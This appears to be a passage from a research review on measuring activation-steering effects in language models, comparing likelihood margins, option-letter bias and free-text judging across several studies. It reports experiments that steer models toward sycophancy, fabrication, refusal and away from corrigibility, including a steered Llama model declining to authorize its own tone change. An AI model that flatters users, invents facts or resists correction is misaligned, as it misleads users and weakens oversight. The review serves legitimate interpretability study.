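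The sentiment results from Gao and colleagues suggest that a trait can be obvious in text without the probe and the judge agreeing. Positive sentiment is about as visible in text as sadness, yet the probe reading reached its target every time while the judge's scores changed only slightly. This is probably because Gao and colleagues set the steering strength to reach the probe's target and took the reading at the edited layers. The two studies also differ in their prompts and steering strengths, so the comparison is only suggestive. Running the finished Curveball answers through the unsteered models, and correlating the classifier's readings with the judge's scores answer by answer, would show how much of the agreement between classifier and judge came from the text itself.

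## Shifts in the likelihood of an answer

Unlike a probe reading, which describes activations, token probabilities determine what the model is likely to write. An experimenter can supply two answers to a question, compute the probability the model gives each, and check whether steering changes their relative probability. Such a shift is a change in the model's output distribution, but it is harder to interpret. In several recent experiments, much of the gain depended on the letter attached to an answer rather than the answer's meaning.

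### The margin and its relatives

The log-likelihood of an answer y to a prompt x is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. For a target answer y⁺ and an opposed answer y⁻, the likelihood margin is

m = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)

and the effect of steering is Δm, the steered margin minus the unsteered one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat multiplies the odds of the target over its rival by about 2.7. When each answer is a single token, such as A or B, the margin equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum.

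Some studies apply the two-answer softmax formula to the margin, which gives a probability that ignores every other token:

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

*How Far Can You Steer?* uses the average of π as its behavioral score. Forced-choice accuracy uses only the sign of the margin, counting the questions on which the target answer is more probable.

Averages of these measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose steering lowers one question's margin from 6 to 4 and raises another's from −0.5 to 0.5. The average margin falls by 0.5 nats, the average π rises by 0.11, and accuracy rises from 50 to 100 percent. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, preferred the logit difference because it is likely to respond more linearly to a change in activations. The argument for π is that it gives little weight to questions where the model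 strongly favors the same answer before and after steering.

When answers differ in length, total log-likelihood and average log-likelihood per token can rank them differently. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a total of −1.39 and an average of −0.69, while six tokens at 0.7 each have a total of −2.14 and an average of −0.36, so the short answer has the higher total and the long one has the higher average. Averaging also makes some steering effects look smaller. If an edit adds 1 nat to the log-likelihood of the first token alone, the six-token answer gains 1 nat in total but only 0.17 per token. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) scores complete answers by the average, while *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses the total and includes the token that ends the answer.

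### What the margin detects and what it leaves out

The margin's main advantage is that it detects changes too small or too rare to appear in a sample. If only two answers are possible and steering raises the target's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the margin rises by 2.3 nats. An experimenter who samples 100 steered answers has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the target. The margin also gives a separate result for each question, which would otherwise require sampling each one many times.

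Its main weakness is that it compares two answers the experimenter wrote and ignores everything else the model could write. Suppose an unsteered model gives A a probability of 0.02 and B a probability of 0.06, and steering lowers these to 0.001 and 0.0005. Then π rises from 0.25 to 0.67, which looks like a successful reversal. But the steered model will begin its reply with some other token 99.85 percent of the time, perhaps to refuse or produce nonsense. Reporting the combined probability of A and B would reveal this.

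A model can also rank one letter first and then give the other answer in its text. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the written answers of instruction-tuned models and are more sensitive to prompt format than those answers are. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example from Llama 2 7B Chat. It also explains that researchers began ranking options by probability because earlier models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their free answers were often uninterpretable. Neither study steered a model. *My Answer is C* tested only the first token, so it leaves open whether scoring complete answers would do better.

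Even when experimenters measure the probability of a complete answer, the model may never generate that answer. To score the third token, they supply the first two, whether or not the model would have written them. Steering can make the answer more likely while the model keeps using different words to express the same idea or its opposite.

### Truthfulness and attention heads

An early steering method shows how far the two kinds of test can diverge. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA 7B toward truthful answers by editing attention heads instead of the residual stream. They trained a probe on the output of each head to tell true answers from false ones, and the best head reached 83.3 percent accuracy on validation data. They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. At every step of generation, they added

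ασθ

to each selected head's output. Here θ is the direction from the average false activation to the average true one, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. The strength α was 15, so each head moved by 15 of its own standard deviations.

The test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, a model is correct if it gives the highest probability to a truthful answer. In the generation version, the model writes its own answer, and two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judge it, one for truthfulness and the other for informativeness. The final score is the share of answers judged truthful multiplied by the share judged informative, so a model that always replies "I have no comment" scores zero.

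| Model | Multiple choice, before → after | Truthful × informative, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.7% → 25.9% | 30.5% → 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 27.8% → 31.9% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 33.3% → 38.9% | 51.5% → 74.0% |

For LLaMA, Li and colleagues built the directions and tuned the strength on 5 percent of the questions. When they used half the questions, multiple-choice accuracy reached 28.8 percent, still a small gain compared with the change in written answers. The written answers changed partly because the model became more cautious. The truthful rate rose from 31.6 to 49.1 percent, but dividing the scores implies that the informative rate fell from about 97 to 89 percent. Most of the gain remains after accounting for this drop.

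One possible explanation is that steering raised many margins without changing the ranking, since accuracy changes only when a truthful answer overtakes every false one. Li and colleagues report accuracy but not margins. Another possibility is that the steered model wrote truthful answers unlike those on the list. Multiple-choice accuracy can change more on other material. With the same directions and strength, it rose from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

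### Dependence on the option letter

Tan and colleagues first described in detail how steering effects vary from question to question. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets, most of them two-choice questions about a model's persona, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured steerability as the slope of the margin against strength, as Bhattarai and Alhanai later did. On several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the target answer. They call these questions anti-steerable, and Braun later measured the same problem as wrong-way shifts.

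Part of the variation depended on the option letters. Steering worked better when the target answer was B in a dataset on corrigibility, but when it was A in a dataset on a model's awareness of being a language model. Where the answers were Yes and No, the effect also depended on which was the target. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when building the vectors, so an excess of one letter in the training data can't explain the effect of the letters.

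A model's ordinary preference for a letter can't explain it either. If a model always favors A by 2 nats, that constant is present with and without steering and disappears from Δm. The letter must affect the size of the response to steering. A simple way to write this is

Δm = s + c when the target is B

Δm = s − c when the target is A

where s is the part that follows the answer's meaning and c is a push toward B. With s = 1 and c = 1.5, the margin rises by 2.5 nats on half the questions and falls by 0.5 on the others. The average gain is a respectable 1 nat, yet half the questions are anti-steerable. Some of the less steerable datasets did show two clusters of this kind. But letters accounted for much of the variance in only some datasets, and a good deal remained unexplained.

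Presenting each question with its options in both orders separates the two parts. Half the sum of the two changes is s, and half their difference is c. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* averages choice probabilities over both orders, which keeps a push toward one letter from dominating the result. The average alone does not show how large c was, so both s and c are worth reporting.

CAA could have this problem because it records activations at the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues reasoned that if a dataset captures the intended behavior, these activations should separate by behavior as well as by letter. They found that separation by behavior appeared about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, it appeared suddenly at layer 10.

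### Reassigning the answers

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) developed a stricter test called Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. It keeps the steering vector fixed, changes only the answer encoding, and checks whether the gain follows the answer's meaning or its old letter.

Gao and colleagues' main dataset, NormBank, labels behavior in context as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They paired prompts that shared a setting and a behavior but had different labels. Every prompt listed the options as A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected. They recorded the activation at the end of each prompt, just before the answer, took the difference within each pair, and averaged over up to 2,048 pairs. Because the model was about to choose a letter at that point, a difference between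 expected and taboo contexts could also be a difference between preparing to write C and preparing to write A.

They built vectors from taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected in each of four models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They fixed the layer at about three quarters of the model's depth and the strength at 0.8. They tested each vector on new prompts under all six ways of assigning the meanings to the letters.

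Take the vector from taboo to expected, and change the encoding to A = expected, B = taboo and C = normal. If the vector promotes the meaning "expected", it should now raise A relative to B. If it promotes the old letter, it should still raise C relative to A. With invented changes in log-likelihood, the two cases look like this:

| What the vector follows | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Meaning effect, A − B | Old-letter effect, C − A |
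|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | +2 | −2 | 0 | +4 | −2 |
| Old letters | −2 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +4 |

Under the original encoding, both vectors would score +4, so the usual test can't tell them apart.

The measured effects are in nats, averaged over the four models and three vectors. Before averaging, Gao and colleagues subtracted the effects of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A / B / C | Old-letter effect | Meaning effect |
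|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The old-letter effect was larger under every new encoding. Under two of these encodings, steering toward a meaning made that meaning less likely relative to the alternative.

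The table also gives a rough estimate of how much of the original gain came from the meaning. Across the six encodings, any two meanings occupy every ordered pair of letters exactly once. Averaging over the encodings therefore cancels any constant push on the letters, because each difference, such as C − A, appears once and so does its reverse. The six meaning effects average 1.0 nat, about 22 percent of the original 4.63. This estimate assumes that the push on each letter is the same in every encoding, which is probably only roughly true.

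The models' unsteered accuracy was only 43 to 52 percent across the encodings, compared with 33 percent for guessing. This weak performance doesn't seem to explain the result, because the old-letter effect was still 0.43 nats larger than the meaning effect on the 309 pairs that at least one model answered correctly under all six encodings.

### Letters, rows and models

In these tests, A was always in the first row and C in the last, so the vector's effect might have depended on row position rather than on the letter. To check, Gao and colleagues varied the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. Crossing these choices with the six assignments gave 108 conditions. Here, the term "old-letter effect" also covers effects on the corresponding symbol in another set, such as Z for C.

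| Model | Meaning effect | Old-letter effect | Old-row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Row position can't account for the old-letter effect, which was the larger of the two in every model. Much of this effect depended on which labels were used. In Mistral it was 4.68 nats with A, B and C, but 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers. Qwen is a clear exception because its vectors followed the meaning more than the letters. It also contributed most of the average meaning effect, so the pooled estimate of 22 percent is too high for the other three models.

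The same test on attention heads gave a similar result. Gao and colleagues built a version of inference-time intervention for NormBank and kept the three models in which it raised the target's score on validation data. The gain was 7.54 nats under the original encoding. After reassignment, the old-letter effect ranged from 6.26 to 7.34 nats, and the meaning effect ranged from −3.05 to 1.71. The meaning effect averaged 0.6 nats over all six encodings, or 8 percent of the original gain.

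This pattern doesn't always hold on other datasets. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the old-letter effect was again larger on average than the meaning effect under all five new encodings. For Qwen, the meaning effect was again larger, by about 2 nats. Qwen was often the most accurate model on this task, but accuracy doesn't fully explain the exception, because Gemma also handled the new encodings fairly well and still followed the letters strongly.

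On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions as bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was positive and exceeded the old-letter effect under every new encoding. In three of the four models, this experiment also used earlier layers than the NormBank experiment. On NormBank, the meaning effect was slightly larger than the old-letter effect for vectors taken from halfway through the models, and the old-letter effect was larger only in later layers. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference between the datasets.

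### What the 96 percent figure means

Gao and colleagues also asked which part of the vector produced the letter effect. For each training prompt, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits, which is the direction in which that difference increases fastest. They then found 4 to 16 directions per model that captured at least 90 percent of the squared length of such gradients on validation prompts. They split each steering vector into the part within the subspace spanned by these directions and the rest.

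The part inside the subspace had only 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3 percent of the old-letter effect, while the remainder retained 1.0 percent.

The 96.3 percent is less surprising than it looks, because a small edit changes the logit difference almost entirely through its component along the gradient. If the subspace contains nearly all of the gradient, the part of the steering vector outside the subspace can hardly change that difference, whatever that part represents. The 15.4 percent is more informative, because a random direction would have less than half a percent of its squared length in a subspace this small. The vector's direction within the subspace also matters. Its projection onto the subspace produced an effect of 0.207 on a probability scale, compared with 0.009 for random vectors of the same length confined to the subspace.

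After Gao and colleagues removed the letter component from the vector, the remainder barely changed the meaning score, even when they scaled it up to the full vector's length. Recording activations earlier, at the end of the scenario before the list of options, almost eliminated the old-letter effect but also reduced the meaning effect from 0.017 to 0.007.

Averaging vectors built under all six encodings worked better, reducing the preference for old letters in every model and reversing it in Llama and Gemma. The gain under the original encoding fell from 4.62 to 1.26 nats, close to the 1.0 nat that comes from meaning according to the averaging argument. When the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the gain rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

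The usual CAA vectors already balance A and B, and they did better on a simpler test. When Gao and colleagues swapped the answer letters, the published hallucination and refusal vectors had 94 to 110 percent of their original effect. This is good evidence that the average gain depends on the answers' content. It doesn't rule out Tan's letter bias on individual questions, because when A and B are the target equally often, a push toward B cancels out of the average in both the original and swapped tests.

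### When a label looks like better reasoning

A steering vector can also correspond to an answer word. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which judged every inference in the test to be an entailment. The model correctly inferred from "Alice is a friend of Bob" that Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also inferred from "Alice is married to Bob" that Alice is married to Alice. Adding a steering vector in a late layer raised accuracy on the contradictions from zero to 100 percent.

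The vector had been tested only on questions where "contradiction" was correct. When it was applied to entailments, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. In the data used to build the vector, the model got a contradiction right almost exactly when it wrote the word "contradiction", so subtracting failures from successes mainly recovered the label. Yuan and Vlachos recommend testing a vector on related questions that the model already answers correctly and where the right answer is the other label. Testing it on unrelated questions wouldn't reveal the problem because they don't use those labels.

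### Taking the vector away again

Even when the answer letters don't explain a higher margin, it may come from a direct push toward an answer or from a change in the information the model computes with. To tell these apart, Shih and colleagues first trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write down each intermediate state. They then edited the activation at one written state to flip one of the state's bits, leaving the text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited value in 80 and 91 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent for random edits of the same rank. When they held the edited state fixed and changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, which a direct push toward one answer could not explain.

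They found no such evidence for function vectors, which steer a model toward a task such as English-to-Spanish translation. For comparison, they copied activations from a prompt with correct examples into every remaining layer, which raised the margin by 4.41 nats in Qwen2.5 7B and 2.64 in Llama 3.1 8B. The function vectors achieved 54 percent of this gain in Qwen and 82 percent in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on prompts with correct and shuffled examples. When the vectors were scaled to that typical length, they achieved less than 2 percent of the gain.

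Shih and colleagues also reassigned output labels. They gave the model two arbitrary labels and let the prompt determine which one stood for the correct answer. If g₀ and g₁ are the changes in the margin of label 0 over label 1 under the two assignments, then

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

where S follows the assigned role and T stays with the label itself. S was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama, so steering slightly favored the wrong label. T was −1.09 and 0.23. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93 percent of pairs and Llama on 70 percent, and S became more negative when the analysis included only pairs they had solved under both assignments. The vectors therefore don't carry a general signal for "the correct answer". This doesn't show that they lack information about the task, since a vector that helps a model write Spanish words need not help it choose between arbitrary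 labels.

The last experiment added each vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving only the changes that the layers in between made in response. If the model had already turned the vector into its own task representation, those changes should be enough to preserve the effect.

In all 14 cases, removing the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless the removal came late. The earliest layer at which removal left much of the effect intact ranged from 22 to 24 in Qwen, which has 28 layers, and from 18 to 25 in Llama, which has 32. The models apparently continued to depend on the added vector itself for most of the computation. The experiment doesn't show how later layers used the vector, and subtracting a very large vector may itself disrupt the computation.

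### Matching evidence to claims

Gao and colleagues propose different evidence for each of four claims that a higher steering score might seem to support. The last column gives their results.

| Claim | Recommended evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering raises the target's score | Margin under the original encoding, compared with random vectors of equal length | A gain of 4.63 nats on NormBank |
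| The gain follows a particular feature of the answer | A fixed vector tested with reassigned meanings, different labels and reordered rows, plus tests of layer, position and subspace | Mostly old letters on NormBank, mostly meaning on Social Chemistry 101 |
| Steering responds selectively to context | Matched contexts that should receive different answers | No improvement on NormBank |
| Steering controls generated text | Free answers scored separately from multiple choice | Published CAA vectors sometimes received different verdicts |

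The test of selective control used the matched pairs, such as the chef and the engineer. A vector that improved the model's judgment should widen the gap between the two contexts, but the share of pairs ranked in the right order fell by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points relative to random vectors, depending on the encoding. Simple addition would predict this, because both contexts receive the same vector. If the model responds roughly linearly, both margins move by the same amount and the gap does not change.

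A test with a new encoding also works only if the unsteered model can use that encoding. When Gao and colleagues replaced the answers to the published CAA questions with made-up codewords, the two Llama 2 models decoded them correctly only 71 and 75 percent of the time. If steering failed under that encoding, the model might only have decoded the codewords incorrectly, so the researchers excluded those results from their evidence about behavior.

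The claims are independent. A vector that fails the letter test could still change free text, which contains no option letters, and a vector that passes could leave free text unchanged. Shih and colleagues would add the claim that steering changed a state the model uses in its computation. As evidence, they require later steps to use the edited value correctly, as those steps did in the state-tracking task.

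## Multiple-choice scores compared with free generation

Researchers often test steering on questions with two fixed answers, because these tests are fast and need no judge. But most claims about steering concern what a model writes without answers to choose from. A gain on the questions carries over to free text only if the model's own text reaches a point where the same preference matters and the model then continues in line with it. In experiments that used both formats, some gains carried over and others disappeared, and steering changed sycophancy more in free text than on the questions.

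### Reasons for a gap

The vector may act at different token positions in the two tests. When the answer is a single letter, the model predicts it at the last position of the prompt, so steering after that can't affect the score. In their NormBank experiments, Gao and colleagues added the vector only at that position. That is enough to study a letter, but a 100-token reply depends on 99 more predictions, which the single-letter test doesn't measure. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, distinguishes between steering at the last prompt token only, during generation only, and at both. Comparing these on the same open questions would show whether steering only at the last prompt token is enough to change a reply.

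Small effects can also compound in free generation. Suppose a reply contains 20 independent points where the model could start flattering the user, and steering raises the chance at each point from 1 percent to 3 percent. The chance of at least one flattering remark then rises from 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent, to 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46 percent. On a single multiple-choice question, the same steering would raise the chance of a flattering answer from 1 percent to 3 percent, or only 2 percentage points.

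A steered behavior is harder to sustain over a long reply because each sentence is another chance to lapse. If a model stays in a persona with probability 0.9 per sentence, independently of the other sentences, it gets through ten sentences without a lapse only 35 percent of the time. In practice, one flattering sentence makes another more likely, but a reply that opens by agreeing can still go on to disagree.

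Some behaviors don't fit into a single choice, such as complying with half a request or inventing a detail that neither of two options contains. Listing the options also puts the target behavior into the prompt, in words the model might never have produced on its own.

The unsteered model may also have a different baseline in each format. If it already refuses nearly every request in free text, a refusal vector can barely raise the refusal rate there, even if it can still make the refusing option much more likely on a two-choice question.

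### The corrigibility example

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) sets out four requirements for a test of steering. The test should use open-ended generation in a setting close to the intended use, account for the model's confidence in the tokens it produces, allow comparison across behaviors, and include an informative baseline such as the unsteered model.

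To show why evaluations need open-ended generation, researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward corrigibility with a CAA vector scaled to twice its original length. A system prompt told the model that it was not controllable and should never let users change it. The researchers then asked it to authorize a change to a more formal tone. When the question listed Yes and No as options A and B, the steered model chose Yes and added that it needed to improve its communication skills. Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization", even though they were asking it for that authorization.

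The example became a standard illustration of the gap, but it is weak evidence on its own because it consists of only one reply per format, sampled at temperature 1. Chance could have produced the contrast.

Another example from the same paper shows that a single sampled reply can hide a change that steering made to the distribution of replies. Pres and colleagues steered the model toward myopia, a preference for short-term rewards, and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The sampled reply chose to wait. But at the word that determined the choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" had another 0.16 between them. The short-sighted answer therefore had more than half of the probability, whereas none of the unsteered model's ten most likely tokens led to it.

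Pres and colleagues' evaluation only partly meets their own requirement for open-ended generation. For each of 50 open questions, they had GPT-4 write one answer showing the behavior and one opposing it, then measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each answer. This is the same likelihood margin, applied to longer answers without option letters. They acknowledge that GPT-4's answers may be unlike anything Llama 2 would write.

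Even on this measure, the corrigibility vector had little effect. Pres and colleagues focused on the answers where the unsteered model's preference was weakest. In the top quarter of these, steering lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of the opposed answers by 0.04, but it also lowered that of the corrigible answers by 0.01. For comparison, inference-time intervention raised the value for truthful answers by 0.08 and lowered it for untruthful ones by the same amount.

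### Two larger tests of CAA

Two studies from 2026 tested CAA in both formats on sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Both kept the vector active throughout the reply, but they differed in most other respects:

| | Gao and colleagues | *How Far Can You Steer?* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat | Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Open prompts per behavior | about 51 | 24 |
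| Strength | ±1 on A/B questions, ±2 in free text | same in both formats, chosen to keep losses on three benchmarks within 3 points |
| Longest reply | 100 tokens | 2,056 tokens, or 4,096 on a second attempt |
| Scoring of text | median of three judges, 0 to 10 | one judge, 0 to 4 |

Gao and colleagues used the published CAA vectors. Their results for each model, with 95 percent confidence intervals, were:

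| Behavior | Model | Change in A/B margin, in nats | Change in judged text, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 (2.86 to 4.84) | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 (2.26 to 3.38) | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 (2.90 to 4.70) | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 (2.03 to 3.56) | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 (−1.25 to −0.08) | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
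| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 (−1.17 to 0.58) | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

Refusal is the clearest case of a multiple-choice gain that did not carry over to free text. Steering raised the log-odds of the refusing option by an average of 3.28 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 27. Yet judged refusal in free text changed by −0.13 points (interval −0.54 to 0.18). The free-text test used twice the steering strength, so weaker steering can't explain the difference.

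The scale may partly explain this. One of the three judges gave an average change of exactly zero with an interval of zero width, so its scores almost certainly didn't change on any prompt. This would happen if the replies were already at one end of the scale. If that end was full refusal, the result shows only that the model couldn't refuse more than it already did.

On average, sycophancy fell by 0.48 nats on the A/B questions but rose by 1.11 points in free text. Neither model clearly shows this reversal by itself, because only the fall on the questions was reliable in the 13B model and only the rise in text was reliable in the 7B model. It is safer to conclude that the A/B test would have missed an increase in sycophancy that the judges saw plainly in the 7B model's replies.

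Across the six rows, the size of the A/B gain was nearly uncorrelated with the size of the change in text (−0.04), but six points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Across all seven behaviors in *How Far Can You Steer?*, 48 of the 55 interventions selected at the 3-point limit produced a reliable gain on held-out two-choice questions. The paper then tested the interventions for three of these behaviors on open prompts. As in the wager experiment, the last two columns below split each result into the part that reverses when the edit's sign is flipped and the part that doesn't.

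| Behavior | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | Reverses with sign | Does not reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

The split is approximate because the study used a different steering strength for each sign. Still, sycophancy clearly rose or fell with the vector's sign, while hallucination rose by the same amount whether the vector was added or subtracted. An experimenter who only added the vector would have reported that it successfully increased hallucination.

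Unfamiliar questions don't seem to explain why steering failed for hallucination. The same vectors, at the same layers and strengths, also worked on 150 new two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, reliably shifting answers as intended in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. Choosing between a true statement and a false one may be a different task from deciding, sentence by sentence, whether to make something up.

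### Where the two tests agree

In both studies, adding the refusal vector did not increase refusal in free text. A ceiling effect explains this less fully in *How Far Can You Steer?*, because the average unsteered score was 2.62 out of 4. A ceiling effect is still possible there if the model fully refused some prompts and complied with the rest.

Both also found that steering increases sycophancy in free text, and suggest that two-choice questions understate the increase. *How Far Can You Steer?* rebuilt the sycophancy vectors from questions on a single subject, either politics or research on language technology, and tested them on other questions about the same subject. Adding these vectors had a barely detectable effect on the probability of the sycophantic option, changing it by between −1.2 and +3.0 percentage points. Adding the original vector noticeably raised the judged score in free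 text, by 0.48 points on a four-point scale, though the two effects are measured in different units.

The two studies disagree most about hallucination. Gao and colleagues found an average increase of 1.60 points out of 10 when they added the vector, while *How Far Can You Steer?* found a small increase whether the vector was added or subtracted. The choice of models could explain much of the difference. Almost all of the increase in the first study came from the 13B model, which the second study didn't test, and the 7B model that both studies tested showed no reliable increase.

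The limit on benchmark losses may also have kept the second study's doses too low to produce fabrication. Reply length could matter too, since a 100-token reply is mostly its opening, where the model accepts or rejects a false premise. The two scoring procedures add some uncertainty, because only Gao and colleagues checked their judges against human ratings.

### Which method looks best

The test format can also affect which steering method scores best. Im and Li compared four ways of building a vector for Llama 2 7B Chat: the mean difference, two methods based on principal components (the directions along which activations or their differences vary most), and a classifier. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference gave the target answer the highest average probability for all seven behaviors. For free text, they used GPT-4 to score the outputs and subtracted the score with the vector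 reversed from the score with it added. The mean difference led on four behaviors, and the classifier led on corrigibility, survival instinct and wealth seeking. On corrigibility, the classifier scored 7.58 points and the mean difference 2.28.

The test format may not fully explain the new ranking, because Im and Li also changed the vectors and their strength. For the free-text test, they rebuilt the vectors from pairs of written answers instead of option letters. They tuned each method's multiplier, up to 3, on the multiple-choice questions but fixed it at 1 in free text. The scores for survival instinct and wealth seeking are also hard to interpret, because the scoring instructions give the highest score to a reply that shows none of the behavior. Unless Im and Li built those vectors to reduce the behavior, a higher score means that steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

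The raw refusal scores show an effect that is hidden when only the difference between adding and subtracting a vector is reported. The mean-difference vector scored 10 when added and 9.6 when subtracted, which counts as a win by 0.4 points. The two component-based methods scored between 4.3 and 4.6 whether their vectors were added or subtracted. Those vectors hardly changed refusal on the multiple-choice questions, so their free-text scores are probably close to the unsteered model's. If so, the mean-difference vector raised refusal by about 5 points both when added and when subtracted, and the comparison counted only the 0.4-point difference between the two increases.

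### Tone and topic in summaries

Steering has worked better on properties of a whole text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. They built each mean-difference vector without option letters, from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in the target property. They measured reading difficulty and toxicity with trained models, sentiment with a word list and a classifier, and topic with a statistical model that links words to subjects.

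The effects grew with steering strength and reversed when its sign changed. When the smallest Llama model summarized news articles, average sentiment, where zero is neutral, was −0.55 at strength −2, −0.30 at −1, −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at 1 and 0.79 at 2. Prompting for a pessimistic summary gave −0.30, and prompting for an optimistic one gave 0.27. Steering at strength 2 raised focus on the target topic from 0.14 to 0.25, while prompting raised it to 0.16. Steering was generally more effective than prompting in small models and about equally effective in larger ones.

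Toxicity, by contrast, usually stayed near zero until the steering strength exceeded 2, and by then the summaries were breaking down into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute the low toxicity to safety training. But moderate steering produced toxic summaries when the prompt also encouraged them, which suggests that the vector can strengthen a behavior the model has already begun but can't easily start one that training has suppressed.

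These results are good evidence that a mean-difference vector can control free text, but Braun and colleagues didn't run a multiple-choice test, so we can't tell whether one would have predicted the effect. Successfully changing a summary's tone can also make the summary worse in ways that a sentiment score doesn't measure. At high strengths, steering toward positive sentiment sometimes led models to invent happy events that weren't in the article.

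### From general attitude to exact words

How precisely the target specifies the text also matters. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark that specifies the same behavior at three levels of detail. For example, a model might have to express autonomy in any way, express it by describing choices as its own, or use the exact word "self-authored". The benchmark covers language features, personality and sentiment, with eight targets at each level in each domain, and every test uses free generation.

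A judge rated each reply from 0 to 4 for the target, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. Xu and colleagues combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. Averaging their results for Gemma 2 9B over the three domains gives:

| Method | General attitude | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
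| Mean difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

The paper's text gives somewhat different averages, such as 2.76 and 0.07 for the mean difference at the first and last levels, but the pattern is the same. The mean difference matched prompting on general attitudes but scored near zero on exact wording. RePS, which trains a vector on preferred and rejected answers, kept about two thirds of its score.

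A multiple-choice question about autonomy would test something close to the first column. A higher score on such questions could support the claim that steering makes replies more independent in attitude, but it would be poor evidence that a model will follow a particular phrasing rule.

Exact wording may be hard to produce by steering partly because the vector pushes equally hard at every token, whereas a user can prompt the model to use a word once, where it fits. A vector strong enough to force a rare word is also likely to disturb the rest of the sentence. Xu and colleagues found that the target rating often stayed low even after stronger steering had damaged the reply.

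### Output language

Experimenters can measure a few behaviors directly, without a judge. Srivastav steered seven models between English, Chinese and Spanish, and measured Chinese output by the share of generated characters in Chinese script. English and Spanish share an alphabet, so Srivastav used a language classifier for those.

To find a steering direction at each layer, Srivastav ran principal component analysis on activations from parallel sentences and chose the component that best separated the two languages. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese at strength 5 produced replies with a Chinese share of 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random direction of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share from 0.890 to 0.001, while the random direction left it at 0.866. These are among the largest effects of steering on free text, although strength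 5 moves the activation by five times the average gap between the languages.

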